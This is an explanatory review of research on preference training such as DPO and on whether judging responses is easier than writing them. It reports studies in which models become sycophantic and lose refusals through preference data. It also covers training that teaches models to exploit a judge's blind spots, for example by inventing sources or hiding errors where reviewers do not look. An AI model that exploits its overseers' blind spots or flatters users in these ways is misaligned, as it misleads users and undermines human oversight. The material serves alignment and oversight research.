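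Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is 0.096. With 2,000 dimensions and teachers whose errors are random, the right side is typically around 0.013. They show that in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

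The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy. With further training, its arrow turns towards the difference between the teachers, which is only 57% accurate, less than either teacher.

The student does much better if both teachers make the same kind of error and the weaker one makes more of it. Subtraction then removes most of the error, and the student can reach about 87%. Two models from one family, with similar training data, may be closer to this case. If so, the student learns most from comparing two responses that have the same kinds of faults.

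### A direction without a stopping point

Geng and colleagues labelled the larger Qwen model's response in each pair as better, without comparing the responses. When they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, its labels matched theirs 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the labels based on model size. So a model can learn from the contrast between two responses whether or not anyone finds judging them easy. Someone has to know which of two sources is better on average, but they can learn that from a benchmark with known answers, without examining any of the pairs.

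Model size predicts the better response less reliably on some tasks than on others. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares labels based on model size with known answers. In only about a fifth of the pairs did one response exactly match the answer while the other didn't. In most of the rest, both were wrong. Within that fifth, the labels were right on 84.5% to 89.1% of the agentic pairs but only about 66% of the reasoning pairs.

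The 81 headings show a different limitation. A preference for three headings over two is equally consistent with wanting three, ten or eighty. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so nothing in the pair makes training stop at three. The penalty on drift and the length of training have to limit the number of headings instead. The experiment defined quality as the number of headings, so the extra ones did no harm there, but a user would find the result unreadable. The same could happen with caution, politeness or detail, which people want more of only up to a point.

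D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out a related ambiguity in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Suppose the chosen responses would score 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own responses 9. If training makes the chosen responses more probable, the model may get worse. They propose variants of DPO in which the developer specifies whether the chosen response should gain or lose probability, depending on how good the model already is. Geng and colleagues put models in roughly this position in their filtered UltraFeedback test and DPO still helped, so this harm is possible but far from certain.

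### When both responses lose probability

Some pairs with a positive delta made the model worse. In experiments with the Qwen family, Geng and colleagues trained an 8B student to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model, and the student ended with a lower score than it started with. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the student's own, making them less probable teaches the student to avoid good behaviour.

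A falling loss doesn't prevent this, because DPO only requires the gap between the two responses to grow. Writing g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of their log-probabilities, Yuan and colleagues show that one small step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: C × ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

rejected: C × ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient and g⁺·g⁻ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and g⁺·g⁻ is 5, the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of C. The gap has widened by 3 although both have fallen. With the squared lengths swapped, both would rise. Yuan and colleagues saw both fall when they ran DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries.

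In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. Other responses must gain the probability it loses, and the harm depends on which ones do. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

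This could not happen if the logits moved independently, as they do in the Canberra example. In a real network, a token's logit depends on how well the model's internal state matches a vector for that token. Training on the pair moves the internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", and the subtraction cancels much of the negative meaning the two words share. If "Never" is more strongly negative, the remaining difference points towards agreement, and "Yes" lies further in that direction than "No" does.

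The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better than answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so another model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although it was meant to raise it. Gemma 2B's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

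To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states:

score = h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

Here h⁺ is the sum of the internal states over the chosen response and h⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' expression for the chosen response, with the sign reversed and internal states in place of gradients. Pairs with higher scores led to larger falls in the chosen response's probability, but the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the falls. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate no longer dropped. They note that displacement may often be harmless in general training, since DPO has improved many models.

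### How different the two responses should be

When two responses differ in many ways, it is unclear which difference a model should learn from, but training on a pair that is too similar can make the model less likely to produce the preferred response. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether to seek the widest gap in quality or minimal differences.

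D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed CLAIR, a method for building pairs of responses with minimal differences. The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, but Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote at one point that only two were. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number and polished some sentences, but kept the outline of the answer.

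They made 32,000 such pairs and compared them with other datasets that used the same prompts. In one of these, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch, so it still came from a stronger model but differed from the rejected one in many more ways. On average, the two responses in a pair shared 24% of their distinct tokens in that dataset, compared with 43% in the CLAIR pairs. The CLAIR pairs gave the best results. Combined with one of the modified training objectives, they raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65 percentage points and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the tighter contrast.

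Producing these pairs takes more than judgment, because someone has to be able to write the correction. An editor who can fix a paragraph might not be able to write the whole piece, but revising is closer to writing than choosing between two drafts.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that larger differences between the two responses helped. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on code and mathematics. The chosen responses were correct ones from a strong model, and only the source of the incorrect, rejected responses varied. Smaller models' failures always worked better as rejected responses than failures by the model being trained. When a 14B model was trained with a 1B Llama model's failures instead of its own, the share of coding problems it solved rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

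On this view, a response is a set of features, and a pair trains the model along the features on which the two responses differ. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the right answer on the main point. A program that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when every number is negative. It shares most of its features with the right answer, so the model learns less from rejecting it.

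The rejected programs did not need to address the same problem. Cai and colleagues paired rejected programs with the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens, and the results still worked better than gibberish of the same length. Part of the benefit therefore came from learning to avoid general features of weak code rather than from correcting particular errors.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked which difference between responses matters for reasoning problems. They first confirmed the basic effect on Nemotron, an 8B model. Training it to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's worked about as well as training it on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, although SFT on the 7B model's solutions made it worse. They then paired solutions from a single model in all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Accuracy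 on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns is about the reasoning rather than the answer. As evidence, they found that training on 5,000 pairs chosen for a large difference in how well each step followed from the last worked about as well as training on all 16,500. But the improvement from pairs labelled the wrong way round could also mean that DPO helps somewhat here whichever response is labelled better. When Geng and colleagues reversed their labels, by contrast, their model got worse.

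*Differential Information Distribution* offers a way to choose rejected responses that doesn't depend on how different they look. If the chosen responses come from the current model π₀ and the aim is to reach a better model π*, then the rejected responses should come from a model π₋ for which

π₀(y|x) / π₋(y|x) is proportional to ( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )^β

The current model should differ from the source of the rejected responses in the same ways that the target differs from the current model. When Geng and colleagues paired an 8B model's answers with those of its 3B sibling, they in effect assumed that the 8B model still needed more of whatever it had gained over the 3B model. The formula defines the goal but doesn't provide a way to find it, because nobody knows π* in advance.

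*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that a wide gap between the two responses helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. The experiment with headings shows that a model can go far beyond its chosen responses on a single feature, but the evidence for general quality is more mixed. Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the only ones much weaker than the student, helped less than expected from their delta alone.

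### Teaching whatever differs

Developers have adopted the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that using better models to write the responses did not at first improve on the older preference data. Pairs chosen by a GPT judge became much better once the developers widened the difference in quality between the two responses. They combined these with pairs labelled by model size, because the two kinds improved different abilities. They also found that performance on different tasks peaked after different amounts of this training.

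Later tests have been less favourable to labelling by size alone. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took preference data in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced the responses with pairs from one larger and one smaller model. A 1B OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.1 points on average across several model pairs when trained on the replacements. Other student models also did worse with the replacements.

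They blame differences of style. If the larger model uses a feature such as bullet points in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller model in a share p_r, then looking at that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the model that supplies the chosen responses uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that supplies the rejected responses does so in 30%. Bullet points alone then give the right label 75% of the time, if ties are guessed at random. A student can reduce its loss by learning to write bullet points, and more data from the same two models won't help, because a consistent difference between them doesn't average out. Length can differ consistently too. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, Curci and colleagues could perfectly separate the chosen from the rejected answers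 to mathematics problems by formatting alone.

Drawing responses from nine models weakened this link, and three of the four students improved more than they had with a single pair of models, though still less than with the judged data. These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on a 7B OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different students and different pairs of Qwen models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

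Some differences between responses don't show in any single pair. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has answered a factual question correctly will switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. A 7B Olmo 3 model did so 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% afterwards. In nearly half of its training pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 32B gives in to users more than twenty times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

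The rate rose to 35% when Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels. SFT on the chosen responses from the whole dataset produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so most of the effect came from the contrast.

Yet the dataset contained no examples of a model wrongly giving in. Only 11 conversations had a user correct a fact, and in those both responses did what the user reasonably asked. Chosen responses were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user, and removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the behaviour didn't reduce it. A labeller could have judged every pair correctly and had no way to notice what a model would learn from all of them together.

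## The view that judging is not easier in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who make the search argument expect judging a response to be easier than writing one because their examples mislead them. They think of equations and passwords, where a solution is hard to find and easy to check. Even if P and NP differ, it only follows that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy, because NP includes only such problems. Wentworth calls this "a less impressive claim".

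### Programs that halt and products of two primes

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and then ends will do. But no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

To see why, suppose a program H could always predict whether a given program would halt on a given input. Then one could write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program would halt, and halts if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, and no program can always predict halting correctly.

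If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. The hard part is telling whether a program that is still running will ever stop.

A commenter on the post suggested a simpler example. A semiprime is a product of exactly two primes, such as 10,403, which is 101 × 103. Someone who starts with two 300-digit primes can use a computer to multiply them almost instantly. But someone who sees only the 600-digit result would generally have to factor it to check whether it is a semiprime, and nobody knows a fast general way to do that on an ordinary computer.

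Several commenters thought the halting example unfair because the writer needs only one program of their own choosing, while the checker has to deal with every program. If the writer also had to produce every program that halts, the writer's task would be impossible too. The objection is fair as mathematics, but labellers are in the checker's position because they don't choose what the model writes. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), says that writing can be easier than checking because a writer can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while a checker may have to deal with anything.

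### Claims about every case, and authors who exploit blind spots

In discussing the halting example, Wentworth traces the difficulty to two features. One is that the judge has to be right about every possible case. *LLM verification* (2025) gives an example from programming, where it is easy to find out whether code passes a specific test but hard to find out whether it fulfils its specification. Checking that a program correctly sorts one list of ten numbers takes a moment. If each number can be anything from 1 to 100, there are 10^20 such lists, far too many to test. "This contract has no loophole" and "this summary contains no error" are claims of the same kind. A judge can reject such a claim after finding one exception, but has to rule out every exception before accepting it.

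Judging is also harder when the author selects for what fools the judge. A judge who carefully reads a third of a response has a one-in-three chance of reading the part with a randomly placed error. If the author knows which third the judge will read, the author can put the error elsewhere and reduce that chance to zero.

The author doesn't have to intend this, and Wentworth allows that the adversary may be "implicit". *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates the problems of evaluating AI systems that aren't working against people from the problems with systems that are. But training on a judge's choices can have a similar effect even on a model that isn't working against people, because it makes the model more likely to write responses whose errors the judge misses.

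Suppose one response in a thousand contains an error so persuasive that the judge always ranks that response first. In best-of-2, the judge picks such a response about 0.2% of the time. In best-of-1,000 this rises to 63%, and in best-of-5,000 to more than 99%. The judge is equally good in all three cases, but a larger sample is more likely to include a response with such an error.

### Sending unclear work back

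One commenter argued that these difficulties matter less than they seem to when people delegate work. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means. Whoever asked for the pile doesn't need to decide, because they can ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program they aren't sure about. Another commenter pointed out that a simple rule, such as accepting only programs with no loops or recursive calls, covers the most trivial programs.

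Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for work that seems clear to the judge but is wrong, and the judge wouldn't send that back. A commenter on his later post also distinguishes work a reviewer is unsure about from work a reviewer is wrongly sure about, and thinks the second kind is rare if the reviewer is good.

The first commenter's other reply was that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness while a defender has to search everywhere, but if a second AI system shows where the weakness is, the defender can check that one place. Leike relied on the same point when he proposed giving people AI assistants that report bugs. In a well-known case from mathematics, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, but they could see that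 it failed once Percy Heawood had pointed out the error.

But confirming one flaw doesn't rule out others. Another commenter asked how a cycle of reporting and fixing problems could ever show that a program does exactly what its owner wants.

Wentworth added that if flaws that nobody can recognize were common, people would mostly not notice them, so the lack of known examples is at most very weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter answered that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognize, and that in software they can also settle a dispute by attacking the system and seeing whether the attack works. The commenter had looked at some entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking but malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

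The contest covers only tricks that people wrote and then revealed, so it shows little about what a more capable author could hide. The point about hours is stronger, because if very hard flaws were common, slightly easier ones should be common too, and people would keep finding flaws that experts struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. The commenter had not seen any attack that used such a flaw.

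They also disagreed about how often a judge has to succeed. The commenter had listed everyday cases where judging seems easier, such as reviewing papers and catching fraud. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem meant a death sentence. The commenter said that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching bad work.

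This probability may not be enough for training on comparisons. Suppose a model sometimes invents a source to support its answer. Labellers notice the invention 10% of the time, and when they do, they always choose the other response. When they don't notice, the source makes the answer look better, and they choose it 60% of the time. The answer with the invented source then wins 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of its comparisons, so training teaches the model to invent more sources.

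### Evidence supplied with the answer

Other commenters thought Wentworth had misunderstood how checking works in NP. Checking is quick in NP because a correct answer can come with evidence, such as an assignment of values that makes every clause of a 3-SAT formula true. The author of the halting program supplied no evidence. If they had to include a proof that the program halts, the judge could check the proof and send back any that was too hard to follow. One commenter pointed out that it is easy to check a proof that a program computes a given function, even though deciding whether it does is unsolvable in general.

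The semiprime example changes in the same way. If the author hands over the two primes, the judge can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime. So the example shows that an author can know something the judge doesn't, and that the judge should ask for it.

Showing the judge evidence works less well for claims that something is absent. One satisfying assignment shows that a 3-SAT formula has a solution, but nobody knows a short form of evidence that always shows that a formula has none. One commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if the author is honest, showing the judge the plan doesn't make it easy to see that there is no message. Similarly, if someone claims that exactly 5,312 assignments satisfy a formula, listing them shows that there are at least that many, but not that there are no more.

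Where a formal proof is possible, it protects the judge from persuasive mistakes. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) discusses an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The post does not comment on the mathematics because its author did not understand the construction well enough. It concludes that informal expert review won't keep up as models' arguments go further beyond human ability, so computer-checkable proofs, in languages such as Lean, become more important.

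### When nobody can state the problem

A proof is useful only if it proves what people wanted to know. In his later post, Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a proof that a refrigerator is the best one for him by his long-term values. He could not check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. He gives a similar example about hiring a contractor to write code. Tools can prove that code meets a formal description, but he thinks writing the description takes at least as much work as writing the code.

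Wentworth thinks such cases are normal. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find unnoticed faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He contrasts this with the view of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, and that people can therefore safely delegate much of alignment research to AI.

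A commenter who shares much of Christiano's outlook objected that Wentworth was attacking a different claim, because verification can be easier than generation without being easy. A buyer may miss a refrigerator's faults and still find it far easier to choose one than to build a better one. This is a good answer to the question of whether to buy or build. It is less reassuring about training, where judgments shape what a model produces next, as buyers' choices shape what manufacturers make. If buyers can see the price but not how long the compressor will last, manufacturers will compete on price and may use cheaper compressors.

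Saunders and colleagues give climate policy as an example of a task where judging may be no easier than writing. Someone can propose a carbon tax in one sentence, but judging the proposal means forecasting how industries, voters and other countries would respond over decades. If the person who proposed the tax hasn't done this forecasting, the judge has to do all of it.

The difficulty of judging also varies between fields. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a decent record of evaluating work in physics, biology and computer science, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism. It places much of alignment research closer to the sciences, partly because experiments can test it.

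### Whether Goodhart effects cancel the advantage

Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes building an AI system that can take over alignment research from people. One commenter objected that selecting for research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. On this view, evaluation is no easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main problem.

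Another commenter replied that this depends on the field. In mathematics, the commenter said, recognizing good work is far easier than producing it, while in some other fields everything depends on complicated judgments, and alignment is somewhere in between. The first commenter answered that evaluation is easy only where researchers have already found precise definitions for what they study, and alignment researchers have not. The reply was that good definitions are also easier to recognize than to invent.

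The objector also argued that, of all possible ten-page proposals that look good to the reviewer, only a tiny fraction are actually good, because being good is a complicated extra condition. It would therefore be much easier to find a proposal that fools the reviewer than one that is sound. The other side replied that the same argument would apply equally to any imperfect reviewer, and that how well people can evaluate proposals must surely matter.

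Bayes' rule shows what each side is assuming. Let g be the share of proposals that are good, s the chance that the reviewer approves a good one, and f the chance that the reviewer approves a bad one. Then

P(good, given approval) = gs / ( gs + (1−g)f )

Objectors point out that if one proposal in a thousand is good and the reviewer approves 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones, fewer than 1% of approved proposals are good. A better reviewer, who approves only 0.1% of bad proposals, raises that figure to 47%. A better author also helps. If 40% of proposals are good to begin with, even the weaker reviewer's approvals are right 86% of the time. The counting argument assumes the author picks at random from all possible texts, and neither people nor trained models write that way. But optimizing against the reviewer increases the share of bad proposals that get approved, because the bad ones that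 remain are those the reviewer can't detect.

### What changes when there are two responses

Most of this debate is about verification, and some of the difficulties of verification don't arise when comparing two responses. A judge doesn't need to define "tall" to see that a twelve-inch pile of sand is taller than a six-inch one. If the piles are nearly the same height, the judge may choose wrongly, but the mistake matters little.

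A comparison can make the halting problem solvable if the judge knows that exactly one of two programs halts. The judge can run both, one step of each in turn, until one stops. This always gives the right answer eventually, though it may take longer than anyone can wait. If neither program halts, the judge waits forever, and a judge who has to choose anyway can only guess. Comparing doesn't help identify semiprimes, because there is no known fast way to tell which is which when a product of two large primes is shown beside a product of three.

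A second response can also help the judge locate a possible mistake. If two solutions to a mathematics problem first differ at the fourth line, the judge can concentrate on that line. This doesn't work when both solutions contain the same mistake. A labeller may then correctly choose the clearer solution, but training on that choice will do little to remove the mistake, because features the two responses share tend to cancel out in the comparison. The labeller also can't reject both unless the developer has provided that option.

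A judge who misses most flaws can still be useful in a comparison. Suppose the better response has one flaw and the worse has three, and the judge finds each flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others. As a verifier, this judge would find nothing wrong with the worse response 34% of the time. But if the judge picks the response in which it finds fewer flaws, and guesses when the numbers are equal, it will choose the better one 71% of the time.

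That changes if the worse response's flaws are hard to find. If the judge finds each of its three flaws only 5% of the time, and finds the better response's single flaw 30% of the time, the judge picks the better response only 42% of the time. That is less accurate than guessing, so best-of-2 selection with this judge would make the responses worse.

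## Do language models judge better than they write when there is a right answer?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can use it to score both a model's writing and its judging, instead of asking people which response they prefer. Several groups have done this since 2022. Some found that models judge much better than they write, and others found almost no difference.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found a gap between judging and writing on most of the tasks they tried. A program could mark the answers to four of the tasks, including adding two six-digit numbers and finding an assignment that satisfies a 3-SAT formula. They trained models of several sizes on 100,000 solved examples, then added 100,000 answers labelled right or wrong. When a model picked the better of two of its own answers, its pick was right more often than a single answer, except when the model couldn't do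 the task at all and so had no right answer to pick.

Models that correctly judged an answer to be wrong could not always identify the mistake. On 3-SAT, judging the whole answer led to better choices than trying to name a clause the answer failed to satisfy. On addition, naming a wrong digit worked better than judging the whole answer, perhaps partly because a program then checked whether the digit was wrong.

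### Choosing from a model's own answers

Saunders and colleagues trained their judges on labelled answers to the same tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models without that training. They used base models, which have only learned to continue text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and then judged every one. They measured the gap as the accuracy of the answers the model kept minus the accuracy of all 128.

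The model judged answers in several ways. One method used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing and then gave a score from 1 to 10 or a yes-or-no verdict. It also compared answers in pairs in knockout tournaments.

On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, every medium-sized and large model had a positive gap when it judged with written reasoning. The smallest models and Llama 2 7B mostly had a gap of zero or less, although they solved some of the problems. Using the model's probability of "Correct" as its judgment was less reliable, and sometimes failed even for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

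The gaps were modest. In one comparison of Qwen 2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, keeping answers that scored well out of ten raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Keeping only answers that passed three different checks raised it by 3.1 to 7.6 points.

To compare weak models with strong ones, Song and colleagues also divided each gap by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = (accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of all answers) / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

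They computed this for each question and averaged the results. When the judge reasoned and gave a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model, but the ordinary gap did not.

The relative gap, which is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of answers that were wrong, can grow even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge keeps 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's answers are right, about 27.3% of the kept answers are right, a gain of 7.3 points and a relative gap of 9%. If 80% of the model's answers are right, about 85.7% of the kept answers are right, a smaller gain of 5.7 points but a relative gap of 29%.

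On the other hand, a stronger model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot, so a judge has to improve to keep catching the same share of them. Song and colleagues saw this when they used different models as writer and judge. Larger judges widened the gap and larger writers narrowed it when the other model was held fixed.

On GSM8K, training on the kept answers shrank the gap to almost nothing after two or three rounds of judging and training, at a similar rate in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to get a question right at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judges had been rejecting correct but rare answers.

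Two other tasks gave very different results. One was a set of 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, each with a single solution. The other was Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions.

| Qwen 2 model | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | 0.8 |
| 72B | 8.8 | 17.0 | 41.5 | 0.3 |

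On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited from judging, even though it is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. For the 72B model, judging nearly tripled the share of correct grids. A computer can check a finished grid in a few steps, but a language model has to carry out those steps correctly, and the smaller models apparently could not. Song and colleagues think the models' training text included many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku grids.

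Answering a trivia question involves no steps to check. Song and colleagues had expected that a model would either know a fact or not, so judging would add little. The near-zero gaps fit that expectation.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, doubted that models can improve by judging themselves. They asked 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of Llama 2 and 3, to choose the best of their own answers, and compared each choice with an answer picked at random. The tasks were school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers were not significantly better. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 56 tests, so the two exceptions are little evidence that choosing helps.

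But tests like these can miss a small gap. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. Suppose that choosing changes the outcome on 150 of them. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the judge would have to turn at least 86 of those from wrong to right, and no more than 64 from right to wrong. That is a net improvement of about 1.7 percentage points, and several of the gaps Song and colleagues measured were not much bigger. Jiang and colleagues also gave the judge the score of its worst candidate whenever its reply didn't fit the required format. This happened in fewer than 5% of cases on most tests, but it could hide part of a gap that size.

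The trivia results are more reliable because they cover 17,944 questions. Even an improvement of half a point would probably have shown up, so the true gap was tiny. The strongest models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, did slightly better as judges than as writers on nearly every task.

One of their examples suggests another reason why choosing helped so little. Asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, a model answered "Utah", "Utah (State)", "State of Utah" and "Miami". If Utah is right, a random pick is already right 75% of the time. If Utah is wrong, even a perfect judge can't pick the right answer, because none of the four answers names another state.

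Two years earlier, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) had reported in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models sometimes write well and judge badly. Jiang and colleagues point out that the judging task there was different, because the model had to pick the correct answer from a list that included wrong answers it might never have written itself.

### Recognizing a fact before being able to recall it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers use one name for at least three kinds of gap. A factual gap is the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it. A computational gap appears when a solution takes more work to find than to check, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the ability to recognize quality that one can't produce. They think West and colleagues' results concern a different kind of task from factual recall, and that nobody yet knows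 why models are sometimes better at producing answers than at judging them.

They chose to study facts because a fact, unlike a skill, can be traced to particular sentences in the training data. To control that data, they made up 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained eight open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on these sentences alone. After each pass, they asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali cures it, and whether some other substance does.

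The models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them. At some stages, a model judged statements with accuracy well above chance but almost never produced the answer itself. With more training, recall usually caught up, though the gap between verification and recall persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly the whole time, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap open or close.

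Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to recall the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. Larger models kept more of the ability to verify, as did models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

The third stage replaced each original answer with a new one. The models soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one when asked for the cure, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. The new sentences didn't state that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often leave this out too. For example, a news story that names a country's new president may not mention that the previous one no longer holds the office. A comparison that ranks the new answer above the old one would at least contain that information.

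To see whether large commercial models behave in the same way, Davidson and colleagues asked about the closing value of the S&P 500 share index on particular days, the scores of NBA basketball games, and the winning numbers in a lottery, all between 2002 and 2024. People write a great deal about the share index, less about old basketball games and very little about past lottery draws. To make false statements, they shifted the index by up to 2% or the score by up to ten points, or changed two of the lottery numbers. These are the averages over the three subjects, with the models set to a low level of reasoning:

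| Model | Gives the right value (%) | Accepts the right value (%) | Rejects a wrong value (%) | Average as a judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 |

The results followed the order expected from the invented facts. The models could neither recall nor verify facts about old and obscure events. They could verify facts about better-known events but often not recall them, and they could do both for the best-known events. They could never do both for the lottery numbers.

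Guessing exaggerates these gaps, as it does the gap between recognition and recall in people, because a judge that only guesses still scores 50%. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap between the first and last columns, 39 points, even though it judged worse than chance. Davidson and colleagues define a corrected score that subtracts what guessing would achieve. On that scale, GPT 5.4 scores 23 points as a judge, below its 45 points as a writer. But the corrected judging score and the writing score measure such different things that neither the original gap nor the corrected one is strong evidence of whether models judge better than they write.

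Best-of-2 selection, in which a model picks the better of two of its own answers, would measure both abilities by their effect on accuracy. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted a right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judged one right and one wrong score separately, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. If it chose at random when it accepted both or neither, it would pick the right score 84% of the time. If it were equally good at catching its own mistakes, best-of-2 selection would raise its accuracy from 50% to 67%.

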